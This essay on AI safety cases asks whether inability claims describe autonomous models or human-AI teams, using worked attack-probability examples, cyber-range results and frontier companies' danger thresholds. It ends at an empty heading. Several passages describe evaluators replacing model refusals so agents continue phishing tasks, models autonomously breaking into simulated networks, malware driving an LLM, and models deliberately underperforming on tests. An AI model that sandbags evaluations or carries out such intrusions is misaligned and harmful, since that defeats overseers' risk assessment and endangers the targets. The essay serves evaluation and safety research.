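# Whether AI inability claims should concern autonomous models or human-AI teams

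## What does an inability claim say, and about whom?

Before companies release their most capable AI models, they have to decide whether a model could lead to a disaster such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a terrorist's biological weapon. One way to justify the decision is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which raised doubts about whether following design rules made developers look hard enough for the dangers of their own systems. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker,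 perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. Readers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Critics in the older industries complain that safety cases give false assurance, because it is hard to write a good one or to spot a bad one.

An inability claim is a claim that a system cannot cause a specified harm even if no safeguards restrain it. Inability is one of four arguments that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes for use in a safety case. The paper illustrates them with four reasons a robber might never steal a certain diamond. He may be in jail (control measures around the AI), he may be honest (trustworthiness), the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond (deference to a credible adviser, here another AI), or he may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). *Safety case template for frontier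 AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments and notes that developers were mostly relying on it at the time, whether or not they spelled it out.

Anyone who makes an inability claim has to specify who is unable. An autonomous claim is about what the model cannot do when it works toward a goal without human help during the task, while a team claim is about what people of a stated skill and budget cannot do with the model. The two can differ because a model that fails alone might still help a person succeed. For example, an infant cannot walk to a display case and steal a diamond, but an adult thief might be able to use someone small enough to pass between the bars, and together they could take a diamond that neither could take alone.

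Clymer and colleagues consider both autonomous models and human-AI teams. They hold AI systems responsible for a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement, and they allow for human misuse, systems acting by themselves, and mixtures of the two. One of their examples is a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon cookbook, and another is a set of AI systems that earn money and copy themselves across the internet with no human behind them. For the terrorist, they suggest testing whether the model can answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. This tests the model alone, although a person would commit the harm. It may be a good test, but someone has to argue that the model's score indicates what a person could do with its help.

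### One attack, taken apart

Suppose a data analyst decides to break into a water company's network with a model's help. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice who cannot code to a well-resourced state. They would class the analyst as a "technical non-expert", a person with some technical training but little or no knowledge of security, who can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer wants to claim that the model cannot lift a technical non-expert to the next tier, people with one to three years of professional security work. In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the world that the developer asks others to accept.

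Nobody can test the claim directly, because that would mean letting volunteers attack a real water company. The developer instead uses a proxy task, a test task that stands in for a dangerous real-world activity. In cybersecurity the usual choice is a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which a player hacks a target system to recover a hidden string. A computer can mark it, since the string is either right or wrong. Evaluators can also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, which resembles the water company's systems more closely than a single puzzle does.

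If the model fails the exercises, that shows it is useless against the water company only if the exercises require the skills that the break-in requires. An assumption like this, which must hold for one step of a safety case to follow from the evidence, is called a side-claim. Goemans and colleagues attach side-claims at every level of their cyber argument and acknowledge that a few are assumptions with no supporting evidence. They also list defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence in a safety case might fail to support a claim. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a model may pick exercises it happens to be bad at. Another is that skills interact, so adding up scores across exercises may miss part of what the model can do.

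A bad score may also mean that the evaluators did poorly at elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. An AI agent is a model that runs inside a scaffold and chooses its own actions in a loop until it reaches a goal.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, a scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute puts the possible gain from such methods at the equivalent of five to twenty times more training compute. To avoid missing gains that large, its researchers work from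 a checklist. They set a baseline, run a pilot, keep test material from leaking into the tuning, look for and fix egregious failures, and report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

The institute also uses elicitation to model attackers. Malicious people differ in how well they can apply these techniques, in whether they know enough to write a good prompt and judge the answer, and in how much computing they can pay for. Goemans and colleagues therefore conclude that modest elicitation can be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated, whereas a sophisticated attacker calls for the best methods known. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, likewise recommends elicitation to the level that the evaluation's purpose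 requires, which need not be the model's upper limit. So evaluators have already chosen what kind of attacker to model before the test begins.

The developer compares the model's scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts that hardly matter for a weak model start to matter: whether the exercises measure the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

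### A form with blanks

Both kinds of inability claim fit one form:

*No actor of type A, with model M and resources R, achieves harm H with probability above p.*

In symbols, the claim is P(H | A, M, R) ≤ p. For the water company, A is a technical non-expert, M is the model with its safeguards removed, R is $1,000 and several weeks, and H is the break-in. In an autonomous claim there is no A, and the claim becomes that model M, with resources R and no human help during the task, achieves H with probability at most p. R remains because the agent still has a scaffold that someone wrote, a goal that someone stated and a computing budget that someone paid for.

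M is harder to specify than it looks. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and warned that their results described only those agents and set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models. Someone else could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or write a better scaffold. Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold after fine-tuning and for as long as the developer plans to keep the system deployed. Buhl and colleagues, in an illustrative sketch, include a buffer for a year of expected progress in scaffolds and prompts, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

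The number p needs a unit. As illustrations of an acceptable limit, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of deployment, and Buhl and colleagues give one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. Goemans and colleagues decline to name a figure, arguing that nobody can yet reliably measure AI risk against one. The unit matters because tests measure success rates per attempt, while the harm comes from all attempts together. If a hundred analysts each try once, independently, and each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation applies if somebody runs a hundred copies of an agent. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence of safety if attackers of that type are common.

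There are two ways to judge a filled-in team claim. The absolute reading uses what the team achieves with the model, P(H | A, M, R). The marginal reading uses the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than the same people do without it: P(H | A, M, R) − P(H | A, no M, R). Researchers disagree about which reading should decide a safety case. Goemans and colleagues use "uplift" more narrowly, for a rise to a higher tier of attacker, so an analyst who improved greatly without reaching the next tier would not count. For an autonomous claim, the two readings give the same result, because without the model there is no one to act.

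### How much help can an autonomous test contain?

Goemans and colleagues list three ways to run a proxy task, though in practice the amount of human help varies more finely than these categories. The first is a fully automated evaluation. The second is an automated evaluation with human oversight, where a person may add prompts, adjust the scaffold or offer guidance, and evaluators can vary the amount of help to find the least the model needs to succeed. The third is a human uplift study, a randomised trial in which people attempt the task with or without the model.

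| What the person does | In a test modelled on the water company | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| States the goal | Tells the agent to get into the server and return the flag | The model alone |
| Restarts a stuck process | Reboots a frozen virtual machine | The model alone |
| Repairs the scaffold | Fixes a browser tool that clicks the wrong button | The model alone, if the repair would serve any task |
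| Gives a hint | Suggests looking at the login page | A team |
| Splits the task | Hands over the scan, the entry and the search for the flag as separate jobs | A team |
| Steers throughout | Reads each move and redirects the agent | A team |
| Does a step | Writes the attack code and hands control back | A team |

Steering is human direction given to an AI agent during a task, and the last four rows are forms of it. *ProSoftArena (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, has two arrangements for the last row. In one, a human expert watches the run, takes over when the agent makes a critical error, and then returns control. In the other, the agent can use a tool to ask for help, and the expert performs the requested action. Asking for help at the right time is an ability that the watched agent may lack, but in both arrangements the result depends partly on the expert's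 skill.

The upper rows are the difficult ones, because evaluators routinely help in tests that they call autonomous. Goemans and colleagues, citing METR's elicitation guidelines, want evaluators to keep revising prompts, fine-tuning and scaffold until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. A spurious failure comes from the set-up, such as a broken tool or an instruction that the model misread, while a real failure persists when the set-up is in order. Someone has to read the record of a run to tell which is which, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and to sort the causes of failure into categories.

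In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents on twelve tasks, 48 runs in all, generally without assistance, but human overseers still intervened. They intercepted actions that would have affected the real world and simulated the results. In one task, an agent had to get a student's password with a phishing email, and an overseer played the student. Overseers also corrected tool faults, once by scrolling a web page so that the agent would type in the right box, though the agent still failed. When a model refused, they replaced its refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. One phishing run needed ten such replacements, about 6% of the agent's actions. The replacements were formulaic and, according to Kinniment and colleagues, never added task-specific information.

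The line should be drawn at that last condition. A test stays autonomous as long as the people around it supply no information about how to do the task, and it becomes a test of a team when they do. In the form with blanks, A describes skill, and a hint is a piece of skill, so a success that depended on a hint counts only as a success for a team that includes someone who could have given it. A working browser tool is not a piece of skill. Any real attacker would have one, and if a test lacks one, it is because the evaluators didn't provide it. Overriding refusals also leaves a test autonomous, because an inability claim is about the model without its safeguards, so the refusals have to be removed in any case.

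Goemans and colleagues put the boundary a little earlier, since they count any adjustment to the scaffold during a run as human assistance. They have a point, because an evaluator who sees the agent fail to get past a login page and then writes it a tool for login pages has given it a hint in the form of code. A rule of thumb is to ask whether the same repair would have made sense on a task the evaluator had never seen. For repairs between runs, evaluators can also use a safeguard that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for automated tests in general. They tune on some tasks, typically 70 to 80% of them, and report results only on others that nobody looked at during the tuning. If the repairs were effectively hints, they should do little to improve results on the unseen tasks.

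Restarts carry the same risk. Rebooting a frozen machine gives the agent no information, but a person who restarts the agent whenever it takes a wrong path is effectively telling it which paths are wrong. Counting the best of several attempts can also involve a person. In the tests behind *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the newest models solved 55% of the capture-the-flag tasks at least once in ten tries. That is a fair way to count these tasks, because the flag shows which try worked. It may be less clear whether an intrusion into a water company has succeeded, and if somebody has to look through ten attempts and pick the one worth pursuing, A includes that person.

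## If a model fails alone, would an attacker using it also fail?

Suppose the model in the water company example has failed every hacking exercise on its own. This is only weak evidence that the data analyst would fail with its help, because the analyst may be able to do the one step that stopped the model and then let it carry on. The developer would like to rely on the model's solo results, since an automated test costs far less than a trial with volunteers, but it also has to account for what the analyst can contribute.

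An attacker using a model gets about as far as the model does alone if either of two conditions holds. The first is that people of the stated skill level cannot supply the steps the model lacks. For example, an analyst who knows nothing about databases cannot help an agent that gets stuck on one. The second is that their help does not improve the results. A database expert may still add nothing because the agent mishandles the expert's input, or because it is so weak elsewhere that fixing one step hardly matters.

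Help has to include everything a person might do, such as giving a hint, checking whether a login worked, buying a tool, or carrying out the whole attack by hand. If an expert can break into the water company unaided, then on the absolute reading, the claim that he can't do it with the model is false, whatever the model's abilities.

### Eight steps, one of them weak

Take an invented attack with eight steps, all of which must succeed. Assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at the next, so the probabilities multiply. The model completes seven of the steps with probability 0.9 and the remaining one with probability 0.02. Alone, it succeeds about 1% of the time:

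0.9⁷ × 0.02 ≈ 0.0096

An expert who can do any of the steps with probability 0.8 now takes over the weak one and leaves the rest to the model:

0.9⁷ × 0.8 ≈ 0.38

Without the model, the same expert succeeds with probability 0.8⁸, about 17%. So a model that fails 99 times in 100 has more than doubled the expert's chances. A novice who can neither do the weak step nor say anything useful about it stays near 1%, and for him the automated test gave the right answer. (These are the odds of a single attempt, and attackers who can afford many will do better.)

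A second model, with a 0.56 probability of success at every step, also succeeds about 1% of the time alone, since 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.0097. But an expert who takes over one of its steps raises that only to 1.4%, and he would do better working alone. The table also includes the analyst, with an assumed success probability of 0.4 at each step. In each team, whoever is better at a step does it.

| Attacker | Without a model | With the lopsided model (seven steps at 0.9, one at 0.02) | With the even model (all steps at 0.56) |
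|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who cannot do any step | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Analyst, 0.4 per step | 0.07% | 19% | 1% |
| Expert, 0.8 per step | 17% | 38% | 17% |

An evaluator who recorded only whether the whole attack worked could not tell the two models apart. The analyst's row should worry the developer most. The model raises his chance of success from about 1 in 1,500 to nearly 1 in 5, because it does well on the steps he does badly and he can manage the one step it is hopeless at.

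Attackers have already divided the work in roughly this way. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the malware carried plain-language task descriptions in place of the malicious code that scanners look for. When run, it sent these to an openly available Alibaba model, which turned them into commands for the malware to execute. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, said that the human operators had scripted all the control and left only low-level activities to the model. He called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a pilot. It is unclear whether the model made the campaign more successful, but it did make the malware harder to detect. A test of whether the model could run an espionage campaign by itself would not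 have measured that benefit.

### When the steps depend on each other

The multiplication above is too simple for real attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies of AI agents in penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a system's weaknesses. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but lose track of passwords, routes and machines between stages. The agents rely on outdated information, accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked, and pass their errors on to other tools and agents. In one benchmark cited in the review, the success rate across a whole attack was 31%.

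A person might be able to help a failing agent without much technical skill. Imagine an agent that never fails a step but has a 15% chance of losing track of the task at each of the seven transitions between steps. It would finish only about 32% of the time (0.85⁷), even though it would pass a test of each separate step. Somebody might help this agent a good deal by keeping a list of which password opens which machine and checking that each login had worked, which takes much less skill than writing attack code. A developer who argues that novices cannot supply the missing step should therefore check whether the agent is failing at a step or at bookkeeping.

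Dependence can also lower the team's success rate. When the expert takes over the weak step, the agent has to hand over the work and then pick it up again, and an agent that is bad at transitions may do this badly. If each of the two handovers works 70% of the time, the team's success rate falls from 38% to about 19%, barely above what the expert manages alone. The condition that help does not improve results then nearly holds, at least for the expert on the marginal reading, which counts only what the model adds.

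Better software may remove these failures without human help, so a developer cannot assume that an agent will keep having trouble between steps. In one test with several machines, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments, while the strongest comparison system reached them in 3.

### What evidence would establish each condition

To show that people cannot supply the missing steps, the developer first has to find out which steps those are. Evaluators can test each step separately, starting the agent as though all the earlier steps had succeeded, and can test the transitions by having it run two or three steps in a row. Then they test people of the stated skill on whatever the agent could not do. Those people should have the resources a real attacker would have, including the internet, commercial tools and money to hire help. They should also have the model,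 because it may be able to explain a step well enough for a person to do it even if it cannot carry out the step itself.

Even then, the argument covers only the route the evaluators considered. A network usually has more than one way in, and an attacker may avoid a step that seemed necessary. The developer needs a reason to think the other routes are at least as hard, and an expert's judgement is probably the best reason available.

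To test whether human help improves results, evaluators can run the same agent many times with the same budget, let a person of the stated skill intervene at any time in some runs chosen at random, and compare success rates with and without that person. Equal rates support the claim that help does not improve results, provided there were enough runs to reveal a difference.

In a cheaper test, the evaluators act as a perfect helper. When the agent gets stuck, they give it the correct answer and see whether it finishes. In the invented attack, a perfect helper at one step would raise the lopsided model's success rate to 48% and the even model's to only 1.7%. No real person can help more than that at the same step, so if an agent still fails after receiving every missing answer, a developer has good reason to think that weaker helpers would not have rescued it. If the agent succeeds, the developer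 knows which answer mattered and can ask who could have given it.

### People can make an agent worse

A team's failure doesn't reliably show that the model would fail alone, either. Suppose a better model does each of the eight steps with probability 0.9, which gives it a 43% chance of success alone. A novice who doesn't trust it insists on doing two of the steps his own way, where his chance of success is 0.3 each. The team's chance of success drops to 0.9⁶ × 0.3², about 5%. A trial with novices like him would find that their teams nearly always fail, and a developer who concluded that the model was unable to do the task would be wrong, because it succeeds about nine times as often alone.

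A team could never do worse than the agent alone if it could let the agent run untouched and did so whenever the agent would do better. Either condition can fail in a trial. Volunteers who get only a chat window have no agent to leave alone, and volunteers who do get an agent may interrupt it, steer it down a bad path or give up on it early. Novices are the most likely to make these mistakes, because judging whether an agent is on the right track takes some of the skill they lack. Only experiments can show how often this happens with real attackers.

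Even a competent person's attention is also slow and limited. Russo expects that in future campaigns, agents that reason for themselves will free attackers from "human attention bottlenecks", leaving operators to manage only at a high level. If he is right, a trial in which volunteers approve every command would underestimate attackers who let the agent run without approval. A trial meant to support a claim about the model as well as its users therefore also needs runs in which the agent gets the goal, the tools and the budget, and works without human intervention.

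### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a cyber range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can autonomously find and exploit a way through an enterprise network where nobody has planted one. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

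Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account.

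GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended one more run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did not solve it in any attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

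AISI cautioned that the range had no security team and no human or AI response to intrusions, and that it had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well with the simulation. It also reported that a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

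The Astra models solved this range autonomously, but they began further in than AISI had intended. The router error gave them a foothold that an attacker would otherwise have had to gain, as if someone had already done one step in the eight-step example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models as succeeding "without human help", and nobody did steer them. But the experiment also resembles a team in which a person gets the agent past the outer machines, for instance by paying an insider, and then leaves it to work alone.

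### What Sol's failures show

Sol's failures are decent evidence that it can't succeed on its own against networks like this one. The network had no defenders, some protections were off, and Sol presumably had the same head start from the router as the other models. A model that fails under easy conditions would probably fail under harder ones.

The main doubt is whether AISI's tests measured Sol's full ability. AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve results. In separate work, it found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Sol can also complete some long attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives Sol an average success rate of 27% on scenarios that require a model to carry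 out an attack from beginning to end, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

The same failures are much weaker evidence about people who use Sol. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the number of solved runs does not show where Sol stopped. Sol may have got stuck at one point that an expert could have helped it past, like the lopsided model, or it may have been too weak throughout, like the even one.

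The router error gives a little evidence here. If Sol had the same access as the other two models, a person who contributed only that access would not have been enough. That would rule out one fairly common kind of help, since a person can get a foothold by tricking an employee.

The Astra models' behaviour suggests what Sol might have lacked, though this is a guess. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. If Sol mainly lacked that inventiveness, an expert could have come up with the new technique and left the routine work to Sol, but the analyst or a novice could not. Sol's failures may therefore be reasonable evidence about novices but poor evidence about a group of professionals. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by giving Sol the techniques the Astra models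 discovered and running it again.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model did not complete it. AISI pointed out that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A person who could get through the office network might have found the model useful for the rest. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved The Last Ones, a corporate network range, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Neither version had a person helping it.

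### The same model in different hands

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a ladder to explain why one test result means different things for different attackers. A harmful outcome is a gate, and its height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it is. An actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, but a state or a criminal organisation has many more than a novice. AI can add rungs by writing code, planning or troubleshooting, and whether the actor reaches the gate depends on which rungs are still missing.

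The nuclear case is the clearest. A model may be able to explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. For an ordinary person, the condition that people cannot supply the missing steps is about as secure here as in any case, because enrichment requires an industrial plant. For a state that already has scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme, the model may supply some of the last missing steps.

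AI models that could not have produced a virus alone have helped experts do so. In August 2026, researchers used models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate designs for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They had nearly 300 of the designs chemically synthesized and tested, and 16 worked. The models would have scored zero on a test of producing a virus unaided, since they cannot handle materials. The team needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, and CSIS doubts that a novice could soon do the same.

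CSIS therefore wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model. It also asks evaluators to record which bottleneck the model weakens and which human interventions and physical constraints remain, which is close to the evidence that both conditions require. But CSIS bases its argument on an analogy and selected cases, not on measurements of how far each kind of actor is from each gate. The analogy also implies that AI can only add rungs, and it leaves out novices who make a good agent's work worse. It therefore supports the inference from the model to the team better than the inference from the team to the model.

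The analogy still helps in reading Zero Energy, where two models climbed most of the ladder by themselves. Once a model can do that, the attacker's own skill matters less, and a novice who can start the agent and wait 15 hours gets nearly the same result on that range as an expert. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team that was watching, as AISI noted in remarks that Mathur quotes. A novice and a well-funded group would differ most on those two steps, and Zero Energy tested neither.

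## Do published danger thresholds describe the model or its users?

AI companies have to choose between autonomous and team claims when they word their capability thresholds. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do or can help someone do. When a company places its model below a threshold, it claims that the description doesn't fit, so the wording determines whether the claim is about the model alone or about a person using it. For example, if a threshold describes a model that breaks into well-protected networks by itself, a company whose model is below it has made an autonomous claim, which doesn't cover how far the data analyst would get into the water company with the model's help.

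Some thresholds join two descriptions with "or", so a model crosses them by meeting either one. To place a model below such a threshold, the company has to claim that it meets neither. One description may be about the model alone and the other about a human-AI team, and then the company needs evidence about both.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI writes that its thresholds cover both what a system might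 help someone do and what it might do on its own, so whether a claim concerns the model alone or the model with its users varies by threshold.

To claim that a model falls below OpenAI's High threshold in biology is to make a claim about novices working with the model. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The threshold measures how much help the model adds against an unusual baseline, a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A developer therefore can't put its model below High by showing that it adds little to the chatbots already on the market. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may, under certain conditions, relax the safeguards it requires, but the threshold stays the same.

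A model can reach the Critical level in biology in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of "a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention". A claim that a model is below Critical is therefore about both what experts can do with its help and what it can do on its own.

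OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra bears mostly on the claim about experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model's release, reports that Astra fell short of the indicative thresholds on four tests of biological prediction. In one test, Astra predicted how well variants of a viral shell would package genetic material. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. No expert worked with the model in these tests, so OpenAI's argument also depends on the claim that a model this weak at prediction would not help an expert enough to be dangerous.

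The tests are even less relevant to the autonomous claim. A regulated pathogen already exists, so a model running laboratory equipment would not have to design it, and a poor score on design is weak evidence that the model couldn't make the pathogen. In its threat modelling, OpenAI shortens the Critical level to "expert pursuing a novel pathogen", which leaves out the autonomous route. However, at a workshop OpenAI held with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, participants identified laboratory automation as one of the bottlenecks to monitor.

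In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems whose owners have closed the usual weaknesses) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The definition doesn't specify who runs the operations. Operations run by humans seem to count, because the framework separately lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a High-level threat without human direction. OpenAI would hardly need that category if a model could reach High only by working alone.

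OpenAI has since described the High level in two other ways. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and to serve as its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes the corresponding tier as substantial uplift to "small organizations" and lowers the bar for serious harm to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

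These versions can classify the same model differently. A model that helped a single analyst but not an organised group might be High under the 2025 wording and below the corresponding tier in the document for regulators. A cautious safety case would argue that the model meets none of the three descriptions.

A model can again qualify for the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It qualifies if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal". Both conditions concern the model alone, so a model that needs one good hint from an expert is below Critical, however much damage the model and the expert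 could do together.

The users in OpenAI's AI self-improvement levels are its own staff. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A claim that a model is below High is therefore about a human-AI team, and the humans in it are well-paid experts who mean no harm. To assess Astra, OpenAI had it work alone on tasks such as tracing 41 real bugs from the company's past experiments. It scored 78%, which OpenAI placed below the indicative threshold for High. Such tests show how good an assistant Astra would be, but not how much faster researchers would work with it.

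### The other companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage, and to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. A company that follows this advice fills in A, R and H in the form with blanks before testing begins. The table sorts the OpenAI levels above and the cyber thresholds that the Forum collected from its members. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

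| Threshold | What a model does to cross it | Being below it is | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology High | Helps create known threats | A team claim | Novices with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | Helps develop a new threat, or completes the whole cycle alone | Both | Experts |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automation | Both | Unnamed in 2025, later "small organizations" |
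| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Develops zero-day exploits or runs novel attacks alone | An autonomous claim | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement High | Matches a good research assistant | A team claim | OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both | Unnamed |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | A team claim | Unnamed |
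| Amazon, cyber | Helps discover and exploit valuable new flaws | A team claim | Moderately skilled people |
| Microsoft, cyber High | Helps with highly disruptive attacks | A team claim | People of low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, cyber Critical | Helps exploit major flaws, or helps attack hardened targets in novel ways | A team claim | Low-skilled people for the flaws, well-resourced experts for hardened targets |
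| Meta, cyber 1 and 2 | Automates break-ins, or the discovery and exploitation of zero-days | An autonomous claim | None |

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds: significant help to people with limited expertise, and attacks that a model carries out from start to finish without human intervention. It says the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum supposes that they may get less immediate value from the tools and pay more attention to international norms. This is a guess, and a safety case that relied on it would need evidence.

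Microsoft's Critical level is the exception in the table. It covers a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and execute novel, effective strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's campaign condition describes almost the same achievement but requires the model to do it alone. The model from the eight-step example that could do every step but one would fall below OpenAI's Critical level, but it might reach Microsoft's if the targets were hardened and an expert could do the missing step.

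Google DeepMind's wording doesn't identify a user, but "additional expected harm" suggests a way of including all of them. For each kind of attacker, one would multiply the number of attackers by the rise in each one's chance of success and by the damage of a success, then add up the results:

Added harm = Σ (number of attackers) × (P with the model − P without it) × (damage per success)

The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question whether uplift should mean the cumulative effect of many novices or the benefit to one actor who attempts something large. Adding up the increase in each actor's chance of success covers both, but it requires numbers that no company can estimate well. For example, ten thousand novices whose chances each rise by a tenth of a percentage point would add ten successful attacks on average, as would twenty skilled groups whose chances each rise by fifty points.

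Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through versions 3.0 to 3.3 between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons, known as CB-2, to "better track the threat model of concern". An inability claim that refers to CB-2 therefore has to give the policy version, since a revision could put an unchanged model above or below the threshold. The attacker's skill does not by itself determine whether a model crosses CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still placed it below the threshold.

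### The attacker inside an autonomous test

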